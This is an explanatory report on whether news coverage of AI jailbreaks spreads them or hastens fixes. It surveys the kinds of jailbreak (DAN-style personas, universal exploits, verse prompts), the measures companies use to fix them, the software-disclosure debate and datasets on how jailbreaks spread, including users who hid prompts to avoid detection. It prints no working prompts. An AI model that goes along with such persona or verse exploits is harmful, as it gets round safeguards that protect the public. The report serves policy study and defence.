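# Does press coverage of AI jailbreaks spread the exploits or speed up the fixes?

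## What a jailbreak is, how it becomes news and what a fix involves

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train their models to refuse certain requests, including requests for help with malware or weapons, and add further checks around the models. Users and researchers look for wordings that defeat these measures, and news organisations often report what they find. A report may lead readers who had never heard of the jailbreak to try it, but it may also lead the company to fix the problem sooner.

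Developers define the term similarly. Anthropic, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), describes jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. Microsoft (2024) calls a jailbreak a technique that can make guardrails fail, and says the resulting harm depends on which guardrail failed. Readers therefore can't tell just from a headline about a "jailbroken" chatbot whether the model swore at someone or wrote working malware.

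One common type of jailbreak is the persona exploit, which asks the model to adopt a character or mode that allows it to answer without following its rules. *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, lists this as role-play or persona switching. The best-known example is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Persona exploits are written in ordinary prose, so using one takes no programming skill.

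### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) splits a malicious prompt into an exploit, which is the wording that fools the model, and a payload, which is the forbidden request. In a universal jailbreak, the same exploit works with a whole class of payloads, so people can share it and each add their own request. A narrow jailbreak unblocks only one specific behaviour. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks in circulation are universal, partly because reusing an exploit takes less effort, but they did not measure this.

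Anthropic also recognises a milder category, the minor jailbreak. Its filters block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak gets only those requests past the filters. The company considers the jailbreak that led to the suspension of its Fable 5 model in June 2026 minor. If that is right, a jailbreak can attract a great deal of attention without being severe.

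Any jailbreak that makes the news joins many that already exist. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), records a universal jailbreak for every system the institute had tested. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites research by one of its writers that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

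### What a company can change, and how fast

Safeguards are the measures that stop misuse. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI combines refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run alongside it, and offline work to detect and disrupt threats. A fix is any change a company makes that causes a known jailbreak to fail more often. It may be partial, and how long it takes depends heavily on which safeguard the company changes.

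Refusal training is the slowest fix. The developer trains the model on examples of how to respond to harmful requests, which adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Retraining a leading model is expensive and slow, and Piet and colleagues write that the safety training of deployed models often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had released five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in roughly a year, each involving new training. Some of the larger gains come only with a new model. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

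A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. It is separate from the main model, so the company can retrain it alone. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such retraining, which took several weeks. Staff rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, took comments from experts, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and then checked that it still caught harmful requests. They were loosening a classifier that blocked too many harmless questions, but tightening one after a jailbreak involves similar work and can go faster. Earlier that summer, Anthropic had trained a cybersecurity classifier against a technique reported by Amazon researchers and announced it no more than three weeks after the model's release.

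Some classifiers can be updated without retraining. Fortune (2025) reported on a set of OpenAI classifiers that work from a written policy, so a business can change what they block by editing the policy.

The company can also rewrite the system prompt, the instructions it places ahead of every conversation. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours. Nobody had jailbroken the model, so the episode shows only how quickly a company can act once it has decided to. A system prompt is a weak defence on its own, because some jailbreaks get the model to disregard it.

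An account ban removes one user but leaves the jailbreak working for everyone else. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, but that total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, and Anthropic does not say how many involved jailbreaks. Bans probably hinder people who invent jailbreaks more than people who copy them. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, its experts could still find universal jailbreaks late in the testing, but only after setting off many automated warnings, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned. Somebody who copies a finished jailbreak skips most of that trial and error.

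A report may lead to several kinds of change. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen detailed reports from UK AISI. Some led to engineering changes in the product, others to changes in how the company enforced its policies or to further training of classifiers. The same post mentions a fix within one business day, but that fix was for security flaws in an AI agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using, so it doesn't show how long an ordinary jailbreak takes to fix.

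Fixes have drawbacks that give companies a reason to hesitate. Anthropic's new cybersecurity classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

### Hosted models and open weights

All of this assumes that the company hosts the model itself, as with ChatGPT and Claude. Users send messages to the company's systems, which send back replies. When the company changes a classifier or a system prompt, the change reaches every user without their doing anything, though engineers may spread the rollout over a day for stability.

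Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model. AISI points out that the developer cannot patch jailbreaks in such a model, because it no longer hosts the weights. Users can switch off any monitoring and cheaply remove the refusal training with basic techniques. The developer can release a safer version, but the old copies still work. A business that offers an open-weight model to customers can add filters on its own servers, but these don't affect copies elsewhere.

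A news story about a jailbreak of a hosted model may get it fixed sooner for every user. If the model is open-weight, the story can at most influence the next release, and the jailbreak will keep working on every copy already downloaded.

### How a jailbreak becomes news

Press coverage of jailbreaks comes in four kinds, which differ in how much work they leave to a reader who wants to try one.

- **Reporting that a jailbreak exists.** Computer Weekly did this when it covered AISI's findings. Its readers learned that every tested system was vulnerable to some sort of bypass, and that the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours. They learned nothing they could use.
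- **Showing the output.** The reporter prints or describes what the jailbroken model produced. This is evidence that the jailbreak works and gives an idea of the harm, but the reader still does not know how to get the same result. The output can be dangerous in itself if it contains real instructions.
- **Describing the method.** The Hacker News (2025), a trade publication on computer security, summarised in general terms how two jailbreaks worked. A reader would have to write the actual wording, which takes some skill and several attempts.
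- **Printing the prompt.** The reader can copy the text and paste it into a chatbot.

Real stories mix these categories, and links make them harder to separate. An article may only describe a method but link to a page with the full prompt, which readers can then reach in one click.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks has four measures, one of which is "discoverability", meaning how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Printing a secret prompt would therefore raise its score from zero to the maximum, but printing one that thousands of people have already shared would not change the score, although many more people might see it.

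Jailbreaks also reach the public without journalists. Users post them on forums and dedicated websites for others to use. JailbreakChat, which ran from early 2023 into 2024, let visitors upload universal jailbreaks and vote on which ones worked, and it listed the most popular near the top. Researchers publish papers and datasets, sometimes with the full text of the prompts, so that other researchers can repeat their tests and build defences. Official bodies issue advisories, such as the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The center, a clearing house for software flaws sponsored by the US government, named the affected services and the dates on which it had notified the companies, but printed no prompt. The Hacker News article drew on that advisory. Much coverage is second-hand like this, so its effect is only what it adds to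 the effect of the original.

### Uptake, time to fix and how well the fix holds

Uptake, the number of people who try a jailbreak, is much harder to measure than readership because the evidence is in the companies' private logs. Piet and colleagues wanted to test their methods on real traffic from model providers but could not because of data privacy. For part of their dataset, they used votes on JailbreakChat as a stand-in for popularity. Press coverage matters to uptake through copycat use, which is use by people who learned of the jailbreak from coverage and would not otherwise have tried it.

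Some evidence suggests that a public jailbreak saves an attacker a lot of effort. In one AISI test, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known flaw. In a second test six months later, on a different system, the work took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI attributes the change to better safeguards, so the difference is not due to publicity alone. It still suggests that copying a jailbreak can save time, particularly for a novice, who AISI expects would need far longer than its experts to develop such an attack.

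Time to fix is the number of days from a stated starting point to the first fix. The starting point may be the jailbreak's discovery, a private report to the company or publication, and the choice can greatly change the result. The CERT Coordination Center notified five of the seven companies on its list on 6 March 2025 and published on 25 April. If one of those five had made its first fix on 26 April, its time to fix would have been 51 days from the private report or one day from publication.

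A fix is measured by how much it lowers the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a jailbreak yields the forbidden output. A fix may stop the exact prompt but fail against a reworded version, so a proper test includes both. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested several defences against six jailbreaking strategies. A language model generated many similar prompts from a single example of each strategy, and the researchers used these to adapt the defences. The best method, which retrained a classifier, cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% for the strategies it had seen and by 93.6% for variants it had not, so the share of attacks that still got through was about sixteen times as large for the variants. These were laboratory results on older models, and the attackers did not respond to the new defence as real ones would.

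Fixes also become less effective over time. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% as new ones appeared. A new model can also bring back an old weakness, so OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

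### What would have happened without the story

To claim that coverage increased uptake or sped up a fix, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the story had never run, a counterfactual that nobody observes directly. Uptake may rise after an article because of the article, or because the jailbreak was already spreading on forums when the reporter noticed it. A company may release a fix the day after publication because of bad press, or because its engineers had been working on it for a month. The effect of coverage on how well a fix holds is the hardest to guess. Publicity might push a company into a hasty patch that blocks only the published wording, or it might draw in researchers who find the variants and report them.

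The two jailbreaks in the CERT Coordination Center's advisory show how the press could be credited with fixes it may not have prompted. The advisory states that various companies had altered their services, but gives no dates, and The Hacker News published its article the following week. Most of the companies had known about the jailbreaks for seven weeks, and some may have acted well before the public heard anything. Others may have hurried because they knew an advisory was coming, in which case the planned publication sped up their fixes, rather than the reporting that followed.

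Better evidence would require daily counts of attempts before and after a story, and the company's internal records of when it learned of the jailbreak and when it began working on a fix. Comparing jailbreaks that made the news with ones that did not is a weaker substitute, because reporters tend to pick jailbreaks that are striking, severe or already popular. More people would have tried those anyway, and companies would have had the most reason to fix them first. A comparison that doesn't account for this will tend to exaggerate both the harm and the good that coverage does.

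## Three views of what coverage does

Some people think news coverage of a jailbreak spreads it to readers who would never have looked for it. Others think coverage embarrasses the company into fixing the problem faster. A third group expects little effect either way, because jailbreaks spread through other channels and companies respond only to severity, if they respond at all.

Much of the case against jailbreak coverage comes from research on how journalists report on extremists, and most of the case for it comes from a long-running debate about publishing software flaws. The dispute is therefore partly about how well those lessons apply to chatbots.

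### Coverage spreads exploits

*The Oxygen of Amplification* (Phillips, 2018) describes in detail how reporting can strengthen what it exposes. Whitney Phillips, who studies online culture, wrote it for the research institute Data & Society. She interviewed 50 people with close knowledge of the news media about the coverage of internet trolls, conspiracy theorists and white nationalists around the 2016 US presidential election. She does not discuss AI, but several parts of her argument apply to jailbreaks.

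Her main concern is how many people coverage reaches. The label "alt-right" dates from 2008, but for years few people outside some insular online circles knew it. In August 2016 Hillary Clinton gave a speech about the movement, and after weeks of print and television coverage it was nationally known. Phillips cites research by Faris, Roberts, Etling and colleagues, who found that far-right outlets influenced the mainstream agenda. In her reading, they could do so only because large publications such as The New York Times and CNN boosted their messages. Coverage made the movement more visible even when the reporter condemned it. By the same reasoning, an article that warns about a jailbreak also makes more people aware of it.

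Coverage can also reward the people it features. Phillips warns that saturation coverage of harassment campaigns encourages more of them, because attackers see that they will get the attention they want. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, profiled Alex Albert, the student who founded JailbreakChat. Albert compared getting a forbidden answer to unlocking the next level of a game, and his newsletter already had several thousand followers. Nothing in the profile suggests that he meant any harm, but a profile like that gives other hobbyists a reason to create something newsworthy.

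Phillips also recommends that reporters treat violent online attacks as contagious, like suicides, mass shootings and terrorism, where coverage can give copycats an example to follow. A printed jailbreak prompt is unusually easy to copy, since the reader only has to paste it.

Some researchers have kept their prompts secret because they feared misuse. Icaro Lab, an Italian group with members from the safety organisation DexAI and Sapienza University in Rome, found that chatbots often answered forbidden requests written as verse. Across 25 leading models, the team's hand-written poems succeeded 63% of the time on average. *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release* (Landymore) reports that co-author Matteo Prandi considered the poems too dangerous to publish and said that almost everybody could use the approach. The team told WIRED, in a story that the AI Incident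 Database reproduces, that it was being careful because the method was probably easier than people would expect.

That is a reasonable worry about uptake, since more readers can use an easy jailbreak than a hard one. The ease also limits what secrecy can achieve. If almost everybody can write such a prompt, a one-line description of the idea gives away much of the method, and the news stories included that description.

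Phillips does not conclude that reporters should stay silent, because if a careful reporter passes on a story, a less careful one may publish it first, the public may miss a chance to learn something, and the problem may not go away. She suggests asking whether a story has passed its "tipping point", meaning that it has spread beyond the community where it began. For a jailbreak, that would mean checking whether people outside the jailbreaking forums already share it. If they do, her argument for holding back is much weaker. Her evidence is also limited because it comes from interviews, which record what journalists saw and feared but cannot measure how many people copied what they read.

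### Coverage speeds up fixes

A slogan has no manufacturer who could repair it. A chatbot does, and people who favour publicity argue that its maker needs a push.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier made this argument about software in a series of essays in the 2000s. Writing for CSO Online in January 2007, he called full disclosure, the practice of publishing a flaw in full, "a damned good idea". He argued on economic grounds that a flaw in a program mostly hurts its users rather than the company that wrote it. But the company cares about its reputation, and Schneier thought that a smart vendor treats flaws more as a public relations problem than a software problem. He concluded that anyone who wants faster fixes should make the public relations problem worse, which bad press does.

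The incentive may be even weaker for jailbreaks. Someone who gets a chatbot to write malware will probably use the malware against a stranger, who may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

### How the argument developed in software

Full disclosure began as a reaction to secrecy, according to *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001). In the early years of computing, people who found a flaw quietly told the vendor. After 1988 they could also tell CERT, the clearing house behind the 2025 jailbreak advisory. CERT checked the flaw, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix existed. A vendor could therefore delay publication indefinitely by not fixing the flaw, and many flaws stayed open for years. Some researchers announced flaws without giving details, but vendors dismissed these flaws as theoretical and occasionally threatened to sue.

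Researchers then began posting complete details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. From the start, press coverage helped get the flaws fixed. Computer magazines wrote about them, and vendors hurried to patch them so they could put out press releases about how quickly they had acted.

Attackers can also read what researchers publish about software flaws. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, called publishing such details "information anarchy" and asked researchers to keep them private. He pointed to five pieces of malicious code, including Code Red and Nimda, that had appeared after researchers demonstrated the flaws involved. This sequence does not prove that publication caused the attacks, and defenders of disclosure replied that attackers had sometimes known about a flaw for months or years before the vendor did. Schneier (2003), in *Locks and Full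 Disclosure*, gave an example from outside computing. Locksmiths and criminals had known of a weakness in master-key locks for over a century, but nobody had discussed it in public, and the locksmiths were furious when a researcher did.

Both camps wanted to shrink what Schneier called the "window of exposure", which he pictured as the area under a graph of danger over time. Danger rises when somebody discovers a flaw, and again as word spreads and when someone announces the flaw publicly. It jumps when someone writes an automatic tool, because people with no skill can then exploit the flaw. It falls once the vendor issues a patch, though never to zero, since many computers remain unpatched. Advocates of secrecy tried to keep the curve low, while advocates of disclosure tried to bring it down sooner.

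The usual compromise, now called coordinated disclosure, is for the researcher to tell the vendor first and publish after a fix or an agreed delay. In 2001 CERT allowed 45 days and Microsoft was proposing 30. Schneier supported giving vendors a head start, but he insisted that this works only while they believe the researcher will publish if they don't fix the flaw.

In 2007 the security expert Marcus Ranum questioned whether disclosure had made anyone more secure. David LeBlanc, in Microsoft's *Attackers, Vuln Finders and Exploits* (2007), thought that Ranum and Schneier were both at least partly wrong. A year later, courts in the Netherlands and Boston had to decide whether researchers could reveal how to exploit a flaw in fare cards to ride public transport for free. Schneier (2008), in *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome*, sided with the Dutch court, which had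 allowed publication, and criticised the Boston court, which had at first blocked it.

Publicity does not always come with disclosure. *Faux Disclosure* (Schneier, 2006) recommends an essay about two researchers who made headlines at a Las Vegas security conference by showing a video of themselves taking over an Apple laptop. The essay calls this "faux disclosure" because the audience heard about a flaw without really learning what it was. A news story that prints a jailbroken chatbot's answer but not the prompt does something similar. It gives copycats little help, but it makes the flaw easier for the company to deny.

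### From software to chatbots

Schneier opposed revealing hard-to-repair flaws in critical systems, and he agreed with Culp that handing out easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible and possibly criminal. But he wanted researchers to publish demonstration code, because vendors tend to deny a flaw until they see it working and because others need the code to check the patch.

It is hard to draw that line for jailbreaks. A software demonstration can prove that a flaw exists and still be of little use to a novice, but a jailbreak prompt is often both the proof and an easy-to-use tool. A reporter who prints the prompt to rebut the company's denials therefore also gives readers the means to use the jailbreak.

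Researchers who report jailbreaks today have complaints much like the ones that started the full-disclosure movement. DexAI's researchers told every company involved about the poetry findings before publishing, and only Anthropic replied, according to eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*. Another researcher complained about Anthropic itself, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), which relayed his account from the magazine IEEE Spectrum. He had worked with colleagues at CERT on seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude, and says Anthropic marked his reports of those two "resolved". Shortly before the company's stock market listing, he tried one of them again, and exactly the same prompts still worked. He says he wrote to the company and got no answer.

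Reports of conventional security flaws can get the same response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, describes several flaws that independent researchers found at OpenAI and the company at first dismissed. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reports.

The two jailbreak complaints are the researchers' own accounts. They offer some support for the argument's claim that a private report can fail to get a response or a fix, but none for its claim that a reporter's call gets a fix when an email has failed.

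OpenAI has endorsed a friendlier case for publicity. In 2023 its president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts about jailbreaks and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its models. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. On that account, publicity can help without embarrassing anyone, because it recruits more testers. But a company could learn much of what those testers find by reading the forums and its own logs, without press coverage.

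Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, accept that disclosure often favours the defence in software, but argue that nobody can assume this for AI. Their framework concerns the publication of AI research, but it applies to news stories as well. Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends, among other things, on whether adequate defences are possible and whether outsiders would have discovered the same thing independently. Jailbreaks illustrate the difficulty of judging this, because the available defences are often partial.

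### Coverage changes little

Tim Van hamme doubts that jailbreaks matter much outside research. He wrote the post *Jailbreaking* for Blue41, a security venture at the Belgian university KU Leuven. In it, he notes that jailbreaking has attracted a lot of media attention, "to the researchers' delight", but says that companies do not care about it and that he cannot entirely disagree with them.

His main reason is that attackers take the easiest route. Anyone who wants a model without safeguards can download an open-weight model whose refusals someone has already removed. That takes effort only once, whereas a jailbreak prompt may need reworking each time the company improves its defences. He adds that a jailbroken chatbot told people little they could not already find through search engines, textbooks or online communities. If he is right, a news story points serious attackers to a method they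 don't need, and the company has little reason to rush a fix.

Van hamme expected this to change as models became more capable and people gave them more autonomy. His post is undated, but its latest references are from 2024, and part of his argument is now out of date. In June 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The more widely available Fable 5 uses the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, so a severe jailbreak of it could give an attacker help that no textbook or freely downloadable model offers. For more ordinary requests, there are still easier routes than a jailbreak.

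Another possibility is that companies respond to jailbreaks according to severity, not publicity. Anthropic says it wants to work this way and has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Besides discoverability, the scale measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on and how little effort it needs. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools gets the lowest rating, however famous it is. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a well-known software vulnerability. In December 2021, when no other tool could have found it, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing new.

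Publicity can still matter on this scale, because a higher discoverability score can move a jailbreak that offers new capabilities into a higher band. A company that followed the scale strictly would ignore headlines about trivial jailbreaks but might respond faster when a dangerous one became public. We can't tell from a draft policy whether a company would really ignore embarrassing headlines.

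Jailbreaks are also replaceable. In 2023 Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz to expect "sort of a race" in which some jailbreaks stop working and people find new ones. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. If so, coverage might affect which jailbreak is popular at a given time without much changing how many people can jailbreak a model.

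### Where the views part

Coverage could increase the use of a jailbreak and speed up the fix at the same time. Schneier's window of exposure is one way to weigh the two effects. Suppose that without coverage, 100 people a day would use a jailbreak once each and the company would fix it after 30 days, making 3,000 uses in total. If coverage on the first day triples daily use to 300, the company has to fix the jailbreak within 10 days to keep the total from rising. A fix after 5 days would halve the total, and one after 20 days would double it. These numbers are invented, and the total counts a harmless prank the same as a working cyberattack, but the example shows why the disagreement comes down to a few factual questions.

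1. **Does the jailbreak spread before the press arrives?** The case against coverage is strongest when a jailbreak is still confined to a small group. Schneier and Van hamme both give reasons to think that determined attackers often have what they need already. But a flaw that a few attackers know about is not the same as one that thousands of casual users know about, so the number of people matters as well as the date.

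2. **Do readers become users?** A reader has to want a forbidden answer and get enough detail from the story to obtain it. Serious attackers may also have an easier route. Many of those who do try will only be curious. Riedl once used a jailbreak to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament, which suggests that a rise in uptake need not bring an equal rise in harm.

3. **Do companies act sooner?** Schneier expects bad press to move companies that ignored private reports. If severity is what counts, they would have fixed the serious jailbreaks anyway and can leave the rest. Even where pressure works, the threat of publication may do most of the work, in which case the story itself adds little.

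4. **Do the fixes hold?** When Schneier wrote about patches, his worry was that many people never installed them. With a hosted chatbot everyone gets the fix, but a reworded prompt may get around it. If that happens soon after the story, the company's haste has gained very little, and any new users the story attracted can carry on.

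## Whether jailbreaks spread before the press arrives

In 2023, most popular jailbreaks circulated among users before they reached the wider web. Someone posted a prompt on Reddit or Discord, others copied and reworked it, and websites that collect prompts picked it up later. The fullest record of this is *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which covers 15,140 prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023.

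### The order in which platforms picked up jailbreaks

The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord chat servers, three websites that collect prompts and two public datasets. The researchers identified jailbreaks mostly by users' labels, such as a "Jailbreak" tag on a Reddit post. They found 1,405, of which 509 came from the websites, 469 from Discord, 425 from Reddit and 2 from the datasets.

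Those labels were loose. Piet and colleagues reviewed 2,674 prompts from the same project's data and accepted only about a third as universal jailbreaks. More than a thousand of the rest were long role-plays from one website, FlowGPT, written to get a single explicit story out of a model.

People who copy a jailbreak often change some of the wording, so Shen and colleagues grouped similar prompts. They compared every pair by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and linked the pairs that were similar enough. They then used an algorithm to identify 131 clusters in this network. They call these clusters of related prompts "communities".

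The researchers then looked at when each family first appeared on each platform. Most started on Reddit or Discord. Websites tended to come last, on average 23 days after Reddit or Discord. The oldest large family, which contains the DAN prompt and its close variants, first appears in the data on 8 January 2023, in a Reddit section for sharing prompts. Its variants began to reach other parts of Reddit and Discord on 9 February. By then journalists were also writing about DAN, so press coverage may have contributed to the later spread.

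The order became less clear towards the end of 2023. Until August, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's new jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75%, and two of the larger families appeared only on FlowGPT. Some of that shift may reflect the explicit role-plays that Piet and colleagues excluded. Shen and colleagues also noticed that users had started to package a jailbreak with a model and release both on a website, using the forums more to advertise them. The 23-day lag therefore describes 2023 and may no longer hold.

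Most of the people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs, and 632 of the 803 accounts did so only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and the busiest posted 36 jailbreaks to three Discord servers over 250 days.

Few families spread far. About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts, and on average these small families reached two sources, involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger ones reached seven sources, involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that effectiveness may explain the difference, because users pass on prompts that work.

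Whether a jailbreak has spread before a reporter finds it depends on the jailbreak. The researchers collected 176 jailbreaks from Reddit's largest ChatGPT section, which had 2.3 million accounts. A jailbreak posted there had already spread beyond the specialist forums, which is roughly the "tipping point" that Phillips asks reporters to look for. But most readers of a story about one of the small families would have had no other chance of seeing the prompt, which would probably have disappeared within weeks without the story.

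### A family that its users kept quiet

One of the larger families spread unusually slowly. Shen and colleagues named it "Anarchy" because its prompts tend to produce unethical or amoral answers. It started on Discord in April 2023 and took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, the researchers found users explicitly asking others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. They conclude only that the delay "may be intentional".

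These users evidently expected publicity to lead to a fix or a ban. Their caution also shows that a forum record can miss how few people know about a jailbreak. A news story in May 2023 would have exposed one that had been in use for weeks but was almost unknown outside Discord. The jailbreak was already on a forum, but that would have been a poor excuse for printing the prompt.

The last example of the family in the data dates from 9 September 2023, about two and a half weeks after the family reached Reddit. That fits with exposure having led people to stop sharing the prompts, but this is a single case, and they may have stopped for other reasons.

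Other jailbreaks may have stayed private for longer without being recorded. The researchers found Discord servers through a public directory and inspected the 20 largest that matched the keyword "ChatGPT", so their data didn't cover smaller servers or private messages. A jailbreak may therefore have started before it first appeared in the data, and the forums' true lead over the websites may be longer than 23 days.

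### Votes and a later snapshot

Votes on JailbreakChat are slightly better evidence of demand for a jailbreak than postings, which show only that it was available. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site, dated from 26 February to 27 December 2023, with the upvotes and downvotes for 76 exploits. Different jailbreaks led at different times, as one would expect if users kept switching to whatever currently worked.

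The votes are less useful for comparing forums with the press. Piet and colleagues counted a jailbreak as "viral" on the day its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) peaked, and ignored its votes before that day. This suited their tests of detectors against a changing mix of jailbreaks, but those early votes are needed to tell whether a jailbreak was already popular before a news story. The archive also has several copies from some days and none from others. The researchers filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between the copies, which would make any sudden jump after an article look gradual.

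They also did not observe anyone using a jailbreak from the site, but simulated this with two kinds of user. A novice picks a jailbreak with a probability equal to its share of the net votes, so one with 300 of the site's 1,000 votes has a 30% chance. An experienced user chooses by how fast the votes are rising, which favors newer jailbreaks. Each simulated day had ten picks, each equally likely to come from either kind of user. The resulting 3,000 prompts are an informed guess about uptake in 2023.

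In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) used software to search Reddit, Discord, Twitter/X, security forums and the code-sharing site GitHub for ways to attack AI models between January and May 2025. They found 198 distinct attacks, of which 42.9% came from Discord, 31.3% from Reddit, 18.2% from GitHub and 7.6% from the security forums.

The paper describes the Discord share as jailbreaks "first seen" there, but its method can't show where a jailbreak first appeared. The researchers collected everything in one pass and did not follow any prompt from one platform to another. Their diagram of a jailbreak travelling between platforms is hypothetical. They found the most jailbreaks on Discord, but some of those could have started elsewhere, even in a news article. They also searched only public forums in English.

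Many of these prompts were largely ineffective. The team rewrote each one in 71 ways and tested the versions on nine commercial models, and only 2.0% of the attempts produced a jailbreak. Counting posts therefore overstates the number of working jailbreaks in circulation.

Nobody can now repeat the 2023 study by Shen and colleagues on the same sources, because JailbreakChat has closed and Reddit banned its main section for ChatGPT jailbreaks in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). That section had supplied 225 of the study's 1,405 jailbreaks.

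### How many people used them

One public dataset directly records people using jailbreaks. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models through a public web page to users who agreed to have their conversations recorded. They collected about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 users between 9 April 2023 and 1 May 2024. They searched these for the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts and report that many of the jailbreak prompts people used were exact copies of ones circulating online.

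DAN had the most users. The researchers counted 531 people who sent it, and they sent it 2,337 times. A prompt for generating erotica had 211 users, but they sent it 3,903 times, or about 18 times each. People sent the seven prompts 9,845 times in total. These people made up at most 0.6% of everyone on the service, or 1,297 users, since some may have sent more than one of the prompts.

These figures are rough. The researchers identified users by internet address, so they may have counted a person more than once if that person's address changed. The totals exclude less popular jailbreaks. The service also let people use ChatGPT without an account, which may have attracted users worried about being banned and made jailbreaking look more common than it was elsewhere.

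DAN was also the least effective of the seven by the researchers' measure. Content filters flagged 15.8% of the answers it produced, compared with 38% to 71% for the other six. The measure counts only offensive answers, so it misses cases where DAN got the model to break a rule in a harmless way. Still, DAN had the most users despite scoring lowest, which suggests that people chose it partly because they had heard of it. WildChat does not record whether they heard of it from a forum, a friend or a newspaper. It also has no data from before the news coverage for comparison, because collection began about two months after DAN made the news.

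Another of the seven prompts shares its name with a keyword of the Anarchy family. Seventy-two users sent it 356 times. If it is the same jailbreak, it eventually spread beyond a handful of people despite its users' discretion. It is unclear from the published totals whether those 72 users began using it before or after it became public.

Even people who set out to test a model's limits spend much of their time on things other than jailbreaking. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) pools 2.2 million conversations, including WildChat and transcripts from events at the hacker conference DEF CON. The researchers read a sample from the DEF CON transcripts and from a site where users shared their "wildest" chats. In most of the conversations they read, people were asking general questions or finding out what the system could do,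 rather than attempting jailbreaks.

Low use before a story means that forums had not turned many ordinary users into jailbreakers, but also that press coverage could add many more. The WildChat figures show that use was still low after the publicity. By then, forums and newspapers together had led about one in 400 of these users to try DAN.

### Criminal forums in 2026

The 2023 datasets cover hobbyists more than criminals, who have a financial reason to find jailbreaks early and keep them private. The nearest thing to a successor is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime forums. The researchers selected 175,290 discussion threads from an archive at the University of Cambridge, all mentioning AI or related terms and dating from November 2022 to 10 July 2026. They sorted the threads by topic with software and read several thousand of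 them.

Jailbreaks were a lasting but fairly small subject on the forums. The topic that covers them grew a few months after ChatGPT's release, but no AI topic passed 100 threads in any month up to the end of 2025. The true figures are higher because the software left many threads unsorted, including 43.7% of those on one site's AI boards. Interest first centred on "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no safeguards. From early 2024 discussion shifted towards jailbreaking mainstream models, which was still a major concern in 2026.

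Information also flows from the press to the forums. Hughes and colleagues found that members took a particular interest in media reports about AI and crime. Discussions of voice cloning and faked video in scams were mostly about stories in the security press, rather than anything members had done. Some forums had set up chatbots that expanded on news bulletins. A jailbreak could therefore start on one forum, reach a journalist and then spread to a dozen other forums as news. A study that recorded only the first posting would attribute all of that spread to the forums.

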